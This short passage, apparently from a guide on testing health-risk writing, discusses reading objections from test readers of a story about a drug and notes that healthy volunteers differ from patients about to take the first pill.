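In the second case, readers' answers about whether they object matter most. If hardly anyone objects, the story may have worked like the anti-smoking film, which frightened people about a danger they already knew. If many object, the writer should find out which passage they resent.

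The test may still miss the readers who matter most, those who have just brought the drug home and must decide whether to take the first pill. A healthy volunteer doesn't face that decision and can read about Carol's collapse and soon forget it.
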